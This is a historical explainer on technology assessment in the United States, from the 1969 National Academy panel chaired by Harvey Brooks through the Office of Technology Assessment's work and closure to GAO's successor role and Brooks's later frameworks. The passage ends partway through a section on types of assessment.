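# Technology assessment since the 1970s: Harvey Brooks's retrospective, the case for broadening out and opening up, and the assessment of advanced AI

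## What is technology assessment, and why did governments take it up?

Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's wider social, environmental and economic effects before they occur, to inform decisions about the technology. The idea took hold in the United States in the 1960s, when some members of Congress wanted advice on new technologies from people with no stake in promoting them. According to the International Association for Impact Assessment's *Technology Assessment*, the American policy analyst Joe Coates first formally defined the term in 1976. He described TA as a class of policy studies that examine what may happen to society when a technology is introduced, spreads or changes, with emphasis on consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed".

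The main early statement of the case for TA is the National Academy of Sciences' *Technology* (1969), a panel's report to a committee of the House of Representatives. The report is also credited to the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm. Harvey Brooks, a physicist and dean at Harvard, chaired both the panel and the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy. He kept returning to the subject, and later critics attacked his 1976 view that assessors should forecast consequences and leave the choice to politics.

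One example is the supersonic transport (SST), a faster-than-sound airliner whose development the US government was paying for in the 1960s. An aircraft flying at that speed creates a shock wave, which people under its path hear as a boom. Someone assessing the SST would study the boom, the engine noise around airports and the effect of exhaust high in the atmosphere. They would also ask which travellers and firms would gain, who would be disturbed by the noise, and what other transport the same money could buy. The assessment would cover more than the aircraft itself. In *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, an appendix to the 1969 report, the panel counted dealers, service stations, highways, accident law and insurance as parts of "the automobile". By the same reasoning, an SST includes its runways, its permitted routes and the law on noise.

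Risk assessment is narrower than technology assessment. It starts from a hazard that someone has already named and estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. For an SST, it might estimate the odds of a crash or the number of windows that a boom of a given pressure would break. Even if the plane passed every safety test, the country would still have to decide whether it wanted one. Federal agencies already carried out similarly narrow safety reviews. The Food and Drug Administration cleared new drugs on safety and efficacy, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared reactors on the risks of radiation and explosion. The National Research Council panel pointed out that neither agency considered much else.

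Cost-benefit analysis can include more effects, but the analyst converts them into money and reports the balance. For the SST, the analyst would weigh the value of passengers' saved time and the manufacturer's aircraft sales against the sum that people on the ground would want for putting up with the sonic boom. The National Research Council panel objected that there is "no agreed-upon algebra" for subtracting one person's pains from another's pleasures, and accepted net figures "only as a very rough first approach". An SST saves passengers time at the expense of people who lose their quiet, and a positive total does not settle whether that is right. The panel drew a comparison with public housing, which people support because it redistributes resources, whether or not it is efficient. By the same reasoning, the panel denied that public-spirited citizens must oppose every technology whose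 losses exceed what the winners would pay.

A forecaster, finally, tries to predict when the SST will fly and how many airlines will buy it. TA needs some of this, but in the National Research Council report's chapter on pitfalls, the panel judged that seeing the full range of possibilities may matter more than picking the likeliest. It suggested multiplying the use of a technology by ten, by a thousand and by a million, and looking at the consequences each time. The United States had four automobiles in 1895 and some 80 million in 1968. Anyone could have worked out early on that a petrol engine pollutes the air more than a steam or electric one, but few would have guessed that cars would become the chief source of urban air pollution. Similarly, assessing a dozen SSTs over the Atlantic would be quite different from assessing a fleet that crossed the continent every hour.

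### The call for early warning

By the late 1960s the federal government was financing nearly half of industrial research and development. It also built highways, subsidised airports and licensed reactors. Several of the technologies it had backed or permitted had drawn public criticism. Pesticides had saved countless people from malaria, typhus and starvation, but they had also killed fish and wildlife on a large scale, and scientists increasingly suspected them of injuring people. Rachel Carson had made pesticides a national issue, and Ralph Nader had done the same for car safety. Early in 1969 an offshore well leaked oil into the Santa Barbara Channel. In the panel's view, the government had leased drilling rights there without enough thought about a large spill. Nuclear power was also a problem because the Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to both promote reactors and police them.

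Congress had to vote on the money and the rules for all of this. The executive agencies that ran the programmes held most of the expertise, and legislators had to settle technical disputes they were poorly equipped to judge. In 1966 the House Subcommittee on Science, Research and Development, under Representative Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, reported that Congress would benefit from an early warning system for developments in technology. On 7 March 1967 Daddario introduced a bill for a technology assessment board that would supply technical information to Congress and the executive branch. The bill failed. His subcommittee held a two-day seminar on the idea that September, and he asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study.

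Brooks's panel of seventeen included the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, the historian Melvin Kranzberg and the publisher of *Scientific American*, Gerard Piel. Its members first planned to study historical cases and ask what they would do differently a second time. In his covering letter to the National Academy of Sciences, Brooks explained that they dropped this plan because technologies and their effects were so diverse that no manageable set of cases could represent them all. The panel therefore based its argument on reasoning about institutions, using examples as illustration, and did not test it against a systematic record of past successes and failures.

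### Who counts the effects on others?

The panel started from the observation that Americans already assessed technology all the time. Companies did it before they invested, and agencies did it before they asked for appropriations. The problem was that the people who wanted to exploit a technology made or paid for the first estimate of its costs and benefits. They asked mainly what the technology would do for them, which meant returns and growth for a firm, and survival and expansion for an agency. When promoters sought public money, their own estimates still supplied the basic material for the debate. Organised groups that already knew they had something at stake could add their views, but others usually didn't until the damage was plain. Brooks (1970) wrote in *The Assessment of Technology*, a *Scientific American* article, that decision makers often have "little incentive, responsibility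 or authority" to consider undesirable consequences for others.

Economists call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. The standard remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay it, through a tax, a lawsuit or a regulation. The National Research Council panel favoured that remedy where it could work and explained why it often fails. Courts deal fairly well with a large injury to one plaintiff but badly with a slight disturbance to everyone beneath a flight path, because no single person has reason to sue. Competition makes the problem worse, because a chemical plant that treats its waste has higher costs than a rival that dumps it.

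The SST also gave the panel reason to think prices alone would not be enough. Even if the law charged the aircraft for every cost it imposed, executives with a professional stake in an American SST, engineers who had built careers on it, economists worried about the balance of payments and politicians concerned with national prestige might still turn "pre-deafened ears to the sonic boom". The panel did not trust the Federal Aviation Agency, which had the task of promoting the aircraft, to evaluate the boom objectively. Officials had repeatedly gone ahead with development while leaving the boom and take-off noise to later research.

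Legal limits on what an agency could consider could have the same effect as self-interest. When the Atomic Energy Commission was considering a permit for a reactor on the Connecticut River, the states of New Hampshire, Vermont and Massachusetts tried to present evidence that heated water from the plant would harm the river. The licensing board refused to hear it because the Commission had jurisdiction over radiation but not heat. A federal appeals court upheld the Commission in January 1969, "with regret" that Congress had provided no procedure for weighing other kinds of pollution.

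The panel thought these incentives sometimes worked against new technology. A cheaper building method threatens established builders, who organise against it, while the poor tenants who would gain from it do not organise. School officials may block a flexible teaching device for similar reasons. The panel's complaint was therefore that some affected people went unheard, whether they stood to gain or lose from a technology. It wrote that "the need is not so much for conflict resolution as for conflict inspiration" when effects are diffuse and distant.

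### Burden of proof, open options and the public

The panel observed that when nobody knew whether a technology was harmful, the burden of that uncertainty had historically fallen on its critics. A profitable trend continued until they could show damage. By then producers and consumers had often come to depend on the technology, and changing course was expensive. Pesticides showed why simply reversing the rule was difficult. Banning each use until someone proved its benefits greater than its suspected dangers would be extremely costly, while allowing each use until someone proved the opposite would take "rather frightening chances with man's future".

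The National Research Council panel took a position in between. It wanted to limit how far a major technology could spread before developers or a public agency had gathered "fairly definite evidence" about its possible harms and the alternatives. But it rejected a general requirement that manufacturers prove each new application harmless. The panel argued that such a rule would leave useful inventions idle, presume an objective measure of net social harm that does not exist, and give up on markets too soon. Congress had already put the burden of proof on the proponent for certain hazards of drugs and reactors, and the panel accepted that it might do so elsewhere. It wanted each case settled "openly and deliberately by the political process", instead of by habit. This position is sensible, but the panel gave legislators no test for deciding which technologies deserve the stricter treatment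 or how much evidence counts as "fairly definite".

The panel's advice on keeping options open was more concrete. It said that, other things being equal, governments should favour projects that leave the most room for manoeuvre later, and should count reversibility as a major benefit and irreversibility as a major drawback. A polluted lake is harder to restore than a polluted river. A reservoir eventually fills with silt, and a dam built today uses up a site that people may need more urgently in future. Planners could still build dams, but they should include the lost options in their assessments, although the panel admitted that it could not say how to quantify them.

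The report is less consistent on public participation. In *Approaches and Recommendations*, the chapter that sets out its proposals, the panel held that decisions about technology require the broadest possible participation and should not go to "narrow elites, whether scientific or political". It also gave a practical reason. Highway planners had consulted engineers and economists, but residents then suddenly learned of the plans and wrecked them at a late stage, when changes cost most. The panel therefore argued that groups with something at stake should be heard early, and that public representatives, like ombudsmen, should speak for interests too weak or scattered to speak for themselves, including those of future generations.

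Yet the same panel thought it neither practical nor desirable to open the whole process to public view. It wanted experts to be able to speculate candidly in the early stages without embarrassment, and it wanted to deal quickly with frivolous claims. Citizens' committees might help but "obviously will not suffice". The panel mostly envisaged a study conducted by professionals, with interests represented through hearings and advocates. Others at the time wanted open conflict. At a seminar series at George Washington University, whose proceedings appeared as Kasper (1969), *Technology Assessment*, the law professor Harold Green proposed an organisation devoted solely to finding and publicising the detrimental side of new technologies.

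The panel preferred a neutral body with the power "to study and to recommend but not to act". It would have no authority to approve or forbid a technology, because the panel thought that choosing among technologies meant choosing among competing interests, which was the work of elected government. The members thought even such a body could do harm, because assessors might find difficulties more easily than the inventions that would overcome them, and interest groups might use a study to attack competitors. Most of the panel doubted that better assessment would reduce total innovation, but Morris Tanenbaum of Western Electric did not fully agree and added a separate statement.

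### What the laws of 1969 and 1972 required

Congress acted on the environment first. In July 1968 Daddario's parent committee and the Senate Interior Committee had held a joint colloquium on a national environmental policy, and Brooks sent a written communication that the U.S. Congress printed with the record. The National Environmental Policy Act followed at the end of 1969. It required every federal agency to prepare a detailed statement, now known as an environmental impact statement, before any major federal action that would significantly affect the quality of the human environment. The agency had to describe:

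- the environmental impact of the proposal;
- the adverse effects that it could not avoid;
- the alternatives;
- the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any irreversible commitment of resources.

The agency also had to seek comments from other agencies with relevant expertise and make the statement public. The items on alternatives and irreversibility come close to what Brooks's panel had asked for, and the duty covered the kind of harm that the Atomic Energy Commission had refused to consider on the Connecticut River. But impact statements differ from TA in scope and in who writes them. Each one deals mainly with the environment and concerns a particular federal action, so a technology that spreads through private sales may never trigger one. The agency proposing the action is also responsible for the statement, so the SST's sponsor would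 have been responsible for describing the aircraft's sonic boom. Brooks later criticised how the statements worked in practice.

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave the job of writing assessments to a new, separate body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Brooks's panel had disagreed over whether the President or Congress should have the main responsibility, and Congress kept it for itself. The Office's basic function was to provide early indications of the probable benefits and harms of applying technology. It had to identify impacts and, where possible, establish cause and effect. It also had to look for other technical methods of carrying out a programme, and for other programmes that would reach the same goal, and compare their impacts. Finally, it had to identify where more research was needed and present its findings to Congress. For the SST, this would mean comparing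 the aircraft with other ways of moving people as well as measuring its noise.

Committee chairs, the Office's governing board, and the director in consultation with the board could all request studies. The board set policy and consisted of six senators and six representatives, equally divided by party, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). It first met on 10 April 1973, seven months before the Office received any money. The Act also required a yearly report to Congress and set up an advisory council, with members from outside government whom the board would choose largely for their scientific, engineering or administrative experience. As the Academy's panel had wished, the Act gave the Office no power to license or stop anything. But it did not provide for the public representatives whom the panel had wanted to speak for weak and scattered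 interests.

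## How did the US Office of Technology Assessment work, and why was it closed?

OTA opened in early 1974 with Emilio Daddario, who had left Congress in 1970, as its first director. The 1972 Act did not define technology assessment or fix the size of the staff, so Daddario and his successors worked out a procedure as they went. *Science and Congress* (Keiper 2005), a history of the Office, describes a usual order of work but no rigid method. OTA's 1985 report on information technology research followed that order closely enough to serve as an example, and one of the report's four case studies is on artificial intelligence (AI).

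### How a study ran

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, OTA staff talked informally with committee members and their aides before any formal request for a study. The request usually came from a committee chair, and OTA also required the consent of the committee's senior minority member. Staff then checked that they had the resources, that they could tell Congress something useful, and that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. According to OTA's *Information Technology R&D* (1985), the House committees on Science and Technology and on Energy and Commerce, along with a telecommunications subcommittee, requested that study to learn how American research was faring after the restructuring of the telephone industry and the rise of foreign competitors.

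Committees asked for many more studies than OTA could carry out. In the United Nations University's *Historical background*, Harvey Brooks described how OTA chose among them. The committees, the director and the Technology Assessment Board (OTA's governing board) negotiated at some length over what to study. Staff merged overlapping requests so that several committees would feel a study was theirs. They also reworded questions so that members with very different views would trust the answers. The director then put a proposal to the Board, which decided whether to go ahead.

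These talks settled much of a study's framing, meaning the choice of problem, options, methods and criteria made before analysis starts. Because the committees had asked about the state of research, OTA's analysts looked at AI mainly as a field that needed money and trained people.

After the Board approved a study, OTA appointed an advisory panel. According to Brooks, a panel had 20 to 30 outside experts and members of the public with a wide range of political views. Roger Noll, a Stanford economist, chaired the 1985 panel, which was smaller, with sixteen members. Eight worked for companies such as IBM, RCA and AT&T Bell Laboratories, five worked for universities, and none came from a trade union or consumer group. Some other panels were more mixed. The one for a 1993 study of drug companies' research costs included economists, activists, industry officials, liberals and conservatives. Panel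 members commented on drafts but did not vote on the report and were not responsible for its contents.

OTA's staff did about half of the substantive research and commissioned the rest from consultants, whose papers they were free to ignore. The staff read the literature, interviewed experts and tried to explain why people disagreed, but seldom did original research. In 1985 they used eleven contractors, including the firm of Joe Coates, who had given technology assessment its first formal definition. They also held a workshop on each of the four technologies and another for federal officials. The AI workshop included Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a programme manager from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the Pentagon.

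OTA then sent drafts to outside reviewers, sometimes 100 or more. About 75 people reviewed the 1985 report or contributed to it in other ways, including officials from other congressional agencies and from the British and French embassies. OTA asked reviewers to keep drafts confidential, but some did not. Brooks thought the leaks often helped, because they alerted the director and the Board to mistakes and political sensitivities before the Board approved a report for release. Staff had begun work on the 1985 report by November 1982. OTA published it in February 1985 at 342 pages and also issued a 31-page version.

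In the chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, the analysts warned that people often exaggerated what AI could do. The field had gone through several waves of optimism and disappointment, because methods that worked on small problems became impossibly slow on realistic ones. After about 25 years, researchers had produced three kinds of commercial product:

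- expert systems, which helped specialists analyse a situation and reach a decision;
- programs that accepted questions in ordinary English;
- image-processing systems that made robots more flexible.

The Defense Department, which paid for most American AI research, had announced plans for unmanned tanks and automated assistants for pilots that were far beyond any existing system. Meanwhile, companies were hiring researchers away from the few universities that could train new ones. Another chapter, *Introduction and Summary*, added that funders who expected quick results and did not get them might abruptly withdraw their support. The case study also mentioned "profound questions" about employment and about machines competing with human intellect, but none of its listed findings addresses them. Brooks's 1969 panel had wanted assessors to look for effects on people outside the transaction,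 but OTA's main concern here was research policy, and it gave much less attention to the consequences of AI.

OTA left the choice of policy to Congress. Its reports normally ended with a list of possible actions, usually including some to suit cautious members and some to suit activists. Analysts dropped the options that the evidence could not support and left the rest for debate. The 1985 summary chapter, however, has no numbered list, and some of its advice is conditional. The analysts advised, for example, that if Congress decided computer design deserved more federal emphasis, it should also expand basic research. They also reported, without choosing between the two views, that some computer scientists saw expert systems as a profitable but small niche and others saw them as the model for most computing within a decade.

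The National Academies, which also advise Congress, usually require a study committee to reach a consensus and make specific recommendations. Some members of Congress would have preferred the same from OTA. "We need clear strategic advice", one leading congressman told the *New York Times*. Brooks thought that presenting options instead probably helped OTA's credibility in the long run. The critic Richard Sclove later disputed that such studies could be neutral.

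### Staff, money and output

Sources differ on OTA's size, mostly because they count different things. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020), a proposal for a new assessment office, gives a legal limit of 143 permanent staff and a total of just over 200 with contractors. OTA's notice of closure (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996) also gave 143. Graves and Schuman put the peak budget at $22 million, or about $37 million in 2019 prices. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), an article arguing for the Office's return, gives $35 million for 1992, which fits the other figures only if it is adjusted for inflation.

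Counts of OTA's reports vary more. Keiper counts a few hundred book-length assessments, and more than 700 publications when other major studies and memoranda are included. Duffany gives about 750, and The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* gives "nearly 800". The larger totals seem to cover publications of every kind. For example, the full 1985 report and its 31-page version have separate OTA publication numbers, so a count of publications could include the same study twice. A fair summary is a few hundred full assessments and between 700 and 800 publications.

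In its mature years, OTA published 20 to 30 reports a year, and each project cost around half a million dollars. Its staff consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. Many staff members had trained in more than one discipline. A former staff member told Keiper that recruits with only a science background often left within months because they found policy work too ambiguous.

OTA's effect on legislation is hard to measure. The clearest case is a study of the polygraph, or lie detector, which a congressional committee requested in 1983. OTA's analysts reviewed the research and found no scientific basis for using polygraphs to screen employees. They found that the test did better than chance in criminal investigations, but that its error rates could be significant. Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs in 1988, and Keiper thinks the study was a large part of the reason.

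Supporters also said OTA saved the government money. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on the Board, credited it with saving $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration and with helping to save $60 billion on synthetic fuels. The synthetic fuels claim is much weaker, because many people opposed the programme and nobody can say what Congress would have spent without OTA's warnings. Some studies persuaded Congress to do nothing, and their effect is even harder to trace. Most congressional aides who answered surveys called the reports useful, although few people on Capitol Hill had time to read several hundred pages. OTA also produced one-page summaries.

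### Why Congress closed it

OTA faced suspicions of partisanship from its first years, when some Board members placed their own aides on the staff. In May 1977 Daddario resigned amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, the Board's Democratic chairman, wanted to install a long-time aide as director. Daddario denied that Kennedy had forced him out, but a Republican soon left the Board and complained of a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took hiring away from the Board, even though one senator privately threatened to halve his budget. Keiper largely credits him with the Office's survival.

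Republicans remembered the dispute over missile defence longer than any other. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In April 1984 OTA released a background paper by a physicist on contract, who thought the chance of a working defence too remote to guide national policy. OTA had not convened the usual advisory panel or consulted interested parties, and the Pentagon and the White House objected strongly. A second report in 1985 was more thorough and balanced, but it still gave SDI's supporters little hope. In 1988 a third, about 900 pages long in its classified version, concluded that the system could stop at best "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles, and Democrats used it to argue for scaling the programme back. OTA had invited trouble by skipping its usual procedure for the first paper, but Republicans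 also resented the second, which followed that procedure, so better procedure would probably not have prevented the quarrel.

Critics on the right had broader complaints. Former staff members told Keiper that 80 to 90 percent of their colleagues were Democrats, and one said that analysts who disliked an idea would find every valid technical objection to it and overlook the reasons in its favour. This charge is more serious than one of inaccuracy, because a report could be slanted even if every statement in it were correct. But the evidence is a few recollections. Nobody Keiper cited had compared OTA's reports systematically, and Democrats had objected to its studies of deregulation.

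Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994. In their House platform, the *Contract with America*, they promised to cut spending and reduce committee staff by a third. Graves and Schuman argue that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted to abolish one of Congress's own agencies so that Republicans would have the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. Their best evidence is testimony from April 1995 by David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Mason said OTA did good and useful work but recommended closing it for the sake of the larger cuts. Closing it saved roughly $20 million a year, about one percent of what Congress spent on itself. Some Democrats agreed with the closure, including Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, who called the Office "a luxury".

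Members also complained that OTA was too slow. An average assessment took 18 months, and Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, thought the Office had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". The 1985 report, which took more than two years, supports his criticism. Former staff replied that they worked on "termites in the basement", meaning slow-building problems, and left urgent ones to others. The National Academies often took even longer over their studies, yet Congress kept commissioning them. The criticism was therefore fair, but slowness is unlikely to have been the deciding reason for OTA's closure.

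In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA stayed neutral in order to survive, and that this strategy also helped explain its closure. An adviser who serves only the president can do well by taking the president's side. OTA answered to two parties, two chambers and many committees, so taking any side would have made it powerful enemies. Neutrality protected it for two decades but left it with few defenders, because no faction relied on it to win arguments.

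Keiper's history offers some support for this, quoting Bimber's own remark that OTA "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way". But it also points to OTA's narrow clientele as a cause. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, so junior members had no direct connection with it, and the many newcomers of 1995 had barely heard of it. The Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office were also officially nonpartisan, and both survived. The Research Service takes questions from every member and answers about half a million a year. Neutrality may have left OTA without passionate supporters, but having so few clients probably hurt it as much, especially as the committees were losing their own staff in the same cuts.

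The most convincing reason why Republicans wanted to close an agency in 1995 is that it would symbolize budget cutting, but this does not explain why they chose OTA. The missile reports and OTA's lack of defenders help explain that choice. The reports had not led Congress to end OTA's funding in the 1980s, and a handful of conservatives tried to end it in 1993 and failed. Resentment of OTA threatened the agency only when a new majority needed something small to cut.

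The Office had defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired the Board, worked with Representative Vic Fazio and Senator Ted Stevens on amendments to keep it funded. One proposal to move its work to the Congressional Research Service nearly succeeded, but James Billington, the Librarian of Congress, opposed it, possibly because it could have cut into the library's budget. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), in the *Congressional Record* of 28 September 1995, listed the subjects OTA had covered, from satellites to waste disposal. OTA closed the next day. The law withdrawing its money followed on 19 November and paid for a small staff to wind up its affairs. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA still exists in law but has no funds.

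Several European parliaments had meanwhile set up offices modeled partly on the American one. In France, a deputy or senator prepares and signs each report with help from a secretariat, and a parliamentary committee discusses it before publication. Germany's Bundestag contracts the work to a research institute, Britain's parliamentary office mostly writes short briefings, and the Danish Board of Technology became known for its citizen panels. Each French report has an elected author with a reason to defend it, which OTA's reports did not have, but opponents may also find it easier to dismiss the findings as one politician's opinion.

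### The Government Accountability Office and attempts at revival

Congress gave part of OTA's job to the agency that audits federal spending, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It provided $500,000 for a trial in fiscal year 2002, and GAO published its first assessment, on the use of biometrics at borders, in November 2002. Outside reviewers thought GAO had done a very good job but doubted that an audit organisation had the right culture for such work. Auditors mostly examine what a programme has already done, whereas technology assessors have to consider future effects and compare untried policies. Congress made GAO's technology assessment role permanent in fiscal year 2008.

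In January 2019 GAO created a larger unit, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. According to Graves and Schuman, it started with 49 staff, planned for 70 by the end of that fiscal year, and expected it might need 140. A little under half of its resources went to technology assessment, and the rest to audits and related technical work. GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published nearly 40 assessments since 2019. It also produces short explainers, including a two-page one that month on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. This format addresses the old complaint about speed, but two pages leave little room for comparing policies or explaining why experts disagree. GAO also lacks a governing board of legislators from both parties, which Grassley had considered one of OTA's main strengths.

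Efforts to bring back OTA itself have repeatedly failed. In 2001 Representative Rush Holt, a Democrat and physicist, found 87 cosponsors, almost all Democrats, for a bill to restore its funding, but the bill failed. In 2004 he and Houghton proposed a separate assessment centre inside GAO, with a bipartisan board like OTA's, but that failed too.

The best chance to revive OTA came in 2019, when a bipartisan House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended it. The House included $6 million for this in its spending bill. Members of both parties also introduced a bill to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology, open it to requests from ordinary members and have it produce shorter, faster studies. The Senate did not match the House funding. Its appropriators praised GAO's new unit and preferred to wait for a study by the National Academy of Public Administration, which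 then advised Congress to build on that unit.

Support shrank after that. The bill to rename and reform OTA had 51 House cosponsors in its first Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to restart the Office. Senator Thom Tillis, the Republican who had sponsored the Senate version, did not plan to sponsor it again.

By then GAO's own budget was in danger. The House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to GAO in June 2025, according to CSRL's *OTA*, a page kept by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which Ralph Nader founded. Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, warned that he would have to reduce staff by 63 percent, stop all technical assistance and invest less in science and technology. Congress did not adopt the cut. The spending law it passed in November 2025 kept GAO's funding roughly level but gave OTA nothing,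 and in April 2026 the Center was still campaigning to bring the Office back.

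## What did Harvey Brooks conclude when he looked back?

Brooks published *Technology Assessment in Retrospect* in the *Newsletter on Science, Technology and Human Values* in 1976, seven years after his panel's report and about two years after OTA opened. He wrote that TA should "ideally" forecast "the full spectrum of possible consequences" of a technical advance, at least as probabilities, and leave the choice among policies to the political process. *Broadening out and opening up technology assessment* (Ely, Van Zwanenberg and Stirling, 2014) quotes the passage as an example of what TA's early supporters expected from it.

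Brooks was dividing the work between two groups. For the SST, assessors would estimate how likely each effect was, and Congress would then decide whether to fund the aircraft. The assessors could do this properly only if they could identify the effects before airlines flew many SSTs and describe them without favouring either side. Because Brooks was stating an aim, the failures of particular studies show how close anyone had come to achieving it, but don't refute him.

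By then, Brooks had many studies to judge. In an address, he said that Congress now demanded technology assessment under other names. He said laws on car safety, consumer products, pesticides, air, water and workplaces all required "more or less elaborate technology assessments" before officials could approve a technology or project. Representative George Brown of California quoted the recent address in a letter at the front of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977).

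### What other reviewers found in the 1970s

The federal National Science Foundation funded 43 technology assessments from 1971 through 1977. It also funded 23 related studies, according to Vary Coates, who had earlier surveyed federal assessment work while at George Washington University. Some of these studies developed methods, and others compiled inventories or reviewed the field. That is about one study of technology assessment for every two assessments, which suggests that practitioners were still unsure how to do the work.

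*Assessing Technology Assessment* (Hederman, 1975), written at the RAND Corporation, set out a model of a successful assessment, and Hederman judged eleven assessments against it. He advised anyone who wanted to be useful to policymakers to focus and limit the study, and to "take sides when necessary". He thought many of TA's supporters were proposing studies that would be "broad, comprehensive, objective, and unusable".

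Hederman's advice conflicts with both parts of Brooks's ideal, which was to cover the full range of consequences and give no verdict. But Hederman judged assessments by how useful they were to policymakers. A narrow study that takes a side may suit the official who ordered it and still overlook the people under the flight path, whom Brooks's 1969 panel had wanted assessors to notice. Hederman also used only eleven cases and measured them against his own model.

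OTA held four days of hearings on the state of the field in June 1976, chaired by Brown. Of the seventeen main witnesses, nine came from companies such as Ford, Monsanto and Coca-Cola, five from federal agencies and three from universities. They knew a good deal about doing and paying for assessments. Nobody spoke for trade unions, consumer groups or environmental organisations, the groups most likely to complain about assessments.

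No witness could name a method that everyone accepted. Lawrence Day of Bell Canada said that his company had tried every workable technique and that "they all have wide holes in them". Don Kash, who directed a science policy programme at the University of Oklahoma, advised sponsors to reject any proposal that depended mainly on a formal method. He thought few useful assessments had come from cost-benefit calculations or from Delphi studies, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until their estimates settle.

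NSF-funded researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied practitioners more systematically. Brooks later cited *Frameworks and Factors Affecting Integration Within Technology Assessments* (Rossini, Porter and colleagues, 1978) for the finding that assessors seldom used the quantitative techniques that theorists recommended. Few practitioners, then, were likely to be producing the probabilities that Brooks had hoped for. According to the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the historian Joel Tarr wrote in 1977 that predicting the full effects of a technological change was nearly impossible.

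Witnesses at the hearings also disagreed about Brooks's distinction between assessment and choice. Guyford Stever, who directed NSF and advised the president on science, largely agreed with Brooks, saying that TA informs decisions but does not make them. Selwyn Enzer of the University of Southern California told the Office of Technology Assessment that assessors disagreed most about how far they should make value judgements and recommend policies. Company witnesses wanted conclusions and recommendations instead of a range of options. Dale Compton, Ford's vice president for research, insisted that experts should agree on the technical data before an assessment began, but he accepted that its social implications were often a matter of judgement.

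The best evidence against Hederman's pessimism came from Kash's own group, which finished a broad, NSF-funded study of offshore oil and gas in September 1973. An NSF report later found that eight executive agencies, several congressional committees, companies and environmental groups had used the study. A comprehensive assessment could therefore find readers, but the report did not establish that any of them decided differently because of it.

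### Where does a technology end?

Brooks returned to technology assessment shortly before OTA closed. He wrote the last chapter before the conclusion of *The uncertain quest* (Salomon, Sagasti and Sachs-Jeantet, 1994), a book on science and technology in developing countries. His description of how OTA chose and ran its studies comes from that chapter. He also asked there why earlier generations had missed so many harmful effects and what other countries could learn from the American experience.

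His examples were mostly chemicals. The insecticide DDT did serious ecological damage once farmers used it on a larger scale than the campaigns against disease-carrying insects had. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they were chemically inert and harmless to people and animals. Scientists did not begin to work out how CFCs deplete the ozone layer until the 1970s. Workers who breathed asbestos during the Second World War fell fatally ill decades later.

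In the United Nations University chapter, Brooks gave two main reasons for these failures. Nobody had expected the use of these substances to grow so fast, and some of the harm became visible only after science had advanced. An assessor who examined CFCs when they were new could have listed every effect known to chemists and still concluded that they were unusually safe. Brooks did not draw this conclusion himself, but the example is awkward for his 1976 ideal, because nobody can estimate the probability of an effect that nobody has thought of.

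He was more explicit about a second difficulty, which was that early assessors treated influence as running only from technology to society. They started with a technology's technical features and traced the effects outwards. Brooks argued that the effects also depend on the laws, businesses and other technologies that surround a device. Television broadcasting, for example, has different supporting systems in different countries, so an assessment of the same equipment may be right in one country and wrong in another.

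The 1969 panel had already treated the automobile as a system that included highways and insurance. By 1994 Brooks had concluded that assessors could not agree on where such a system stopped, so they needed a way to state which part of it they were studying. He proposed eight dimensions on which assessments differ:

1. How specific the subject is. Assessors may study one dam, earth dams or dams in general.
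2. How much of the supporting system they include, such as the airports and fuel suppliers that an airliner needs.
3. Whether they stop at hardware and technical performance or also cover law, insurance, policing and licensing.
4. Which kinds of effect they count, from health and safety to economic, social and psychological effects.
5. How far they follow the effects in space and time.
6. Whether they consider how politicians and the public would react to each proposed policy.
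7. How neutral they try to be. They may gather evidence for a policy that someone has already chosen, compare several policies, or explore where present trends could lead.
8. How far the technology has developed, from laboratory research to widespread use.

The sixth and seventh dimensions complicate the division of labour that Brooks had described in 1976. If assessors have to predict how voters and legislators will respond, they can't leave politics entirely to a later stage. Neutrality also varies between studies, since Brooks counted even a study that supports a chosen policy as a form of TA. The eighth dimension affects what evidence is available. Someone assessing a new aircraft engine on paper must rely largely on theory, whereas someone assessing jets already in service can measure their noise.

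### Five types of assessment

Brooks distinguished five types of assessment, mainly by the first three dimensions. He took some of his examples from air transport, which can also illustrate the other types.

A project assessment deals with a concrete plan, such as building and test-flying one prototype SST. The assessors know the design and the site, and they can usually draw on experience with similar projects. They lack that experience when either the technology or the setting is new. Brooks mentioned the Alaska oil pipeline, which was built in an environment where nobody had built a pipeline before. Environmental impact statements are mostly project assessments.

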